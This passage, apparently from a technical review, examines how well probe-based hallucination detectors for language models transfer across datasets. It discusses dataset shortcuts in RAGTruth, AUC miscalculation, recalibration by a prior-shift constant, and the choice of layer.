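Early results on transfer between datasets were mixed, but scores mostly stayed above chance. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested transfer on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. They first showed that probe performance depends on the token used. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a linear probe trained and tested on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.85 at the exact answer and 0.71 at the last token.

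They then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general truth direction. They counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, to include cases where the signal was reversed, so no score could fall below 0.5. More importantly, the transferred probe usually did no better than the lowest token score within the exact answer, which needs no training. Transfer beyond this baseline was mostly limited to tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts about trivia and films. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several notions of truth for different skills, rather than a universal one.

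Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a shortcut in RAGTruth, a dataset that mixes questions, news summaries and descriptions of businesses based on structured data. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the business descriptions were hallucinated, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flags every business description, without using the response, had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a detector based on attention and on changes within each layer, scored 0.732 on the full set but only 0.395 on business descriptions, 0.636 on questions and 0.577 on summaries. Much of its overall score therefore came from differences between the tasks.

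Without this shortcut, transfer mostly failed. With Llama-2-7B, logistic regression scored 0.795 when trained and tested on RAGTruth, and 0.686 when trained and tested on SQuAD. It scored 0.514 when trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, and 0.448 in the other direction.

Some of these numbers may not measure ranking. The "AUC" for logistic regression often equals its recall to two or more decimals, which suggests that Dubanowska and colleagues calculated it from yes/no verdicts instead of risk scores. For verdicts, the formula is

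AUC = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

A detector that flags every answer has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, so it gets 0.5 even if its underlying scores rank every answer correctly. Changing the threshold would fix this. But SAPLMA's values don't follow this pattern, and it scored only 0.552 when trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, so a bad threshold probably isn't the whole explanation.

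Failure on a dataset can also come from too little training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that 22 detectors scored only 0.43 to 0.57 on RAGTruth, even when the trained ones were trained on it. They used 500 responses, 400 of them for training, and one of their probes had 49,164 input features. Probes trained on much more of the dataset have scored above 0.8, as described earlier. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's best result, 0.915 on HaluBench, is also weaker evidence than they suggest. They treat HaluBench as free of clues in the text, but the full collection includes HaluEval's answers, and their sample may have included some of them.

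### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a detector's scores or threshold to new data. It is most useful when the detector still ranks answers well but the error rate has changed. With a threshold of 0.5, the RAGTruth probe by Rathmayr and colleagues had an F1 of 0.763 across all the generating models. For two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time, F1 fell to about 0.40, even though the probe still ranked GPT-4's responses fairly well.

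If only the share of hallucinated answers changes, from π in training to π′ in use, the correction is to add a constant to the probe's raw output:

b′ = b + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π))

If half the training answers were hallucinated but only 10% of the answers in use are, the constant is ln(1/9), or −2.2. For an answer with a raw output of 0.85, the estimated risk falls from 70% to 21%, so the detector no longer flags it at a threshold of 0.5. Estimating π′ requires some labelled answers from the new source. The correction would recover only part of the lost F1, because precision is lower when errors are rare, and it would not change the AUROC on the new data.

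Rescaling each feature separately can change the ranking. Alansari and colleagues found that token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic than in English, so they converted each feature value to its rank within its language. A typical Arabic value then matched a typical English one. This conversion requires a batch of answers in the new language but no labels, and their cross-language scores already include it.

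Retuning with labels from the new dataset helps more. Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP with Llama-3-8B on Dolly, another set of questions with source passages. It scored 0.500 with settings tuned on RAGTruth and 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly. Retuning recovered some of the signal, but the detector was still weak.

### More varied training data and other layers

Training on several datasets should discourage a probe from relying on the clues of any one of them, but the results depend on how similar the new task is. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained probes on two of three datasets and tested them on the third, using Gemma-3-12B. PEP adds a few trainable vectors to the input before the language model processes it:

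| Training data | Test data | Linear probe | PEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and medicine | TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| Mathematics and trivia | MedQA (medical exams) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| Medicine and trivia | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

PEP beat the linear probe by up to 0.113 AUROC with Qwen3 models when training and test data came from the same dataset, but little of that advantage carried over to new datasets.

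*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) reports better results for errors in individual reasoning steps. Its larger detector, trained on all datasets except the one used for testing, scored between 0.592 and 0.913. A smaller detector did worse on several held-out datasets, by up to 0.40. Neither study isolates the benefit of varied training data, which would require comparing a detector trained on one dataset with one trained on several, using the same total number of examples.

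A different layer may also suit the new data better. For Qwen3 models, Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best layer after the answer was typically 68% of the way through the network on TriviaQA, 69% on GSM8K and 89% on MedQA. Within a single dataset, a poorly chosen layer can make detection much worse. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.741 at 20% depth and 0.898 at 85%. Combining four upper layers raised the AUROC by only 0.017 over the best single layer.

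There is less evidence that changing layers can make a probe work on a new dataset. For their transferred probes, Orgad and colleagues used the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, which requires labels from that dataset. Even with this advantage, the probes rarely did better than the token scores.
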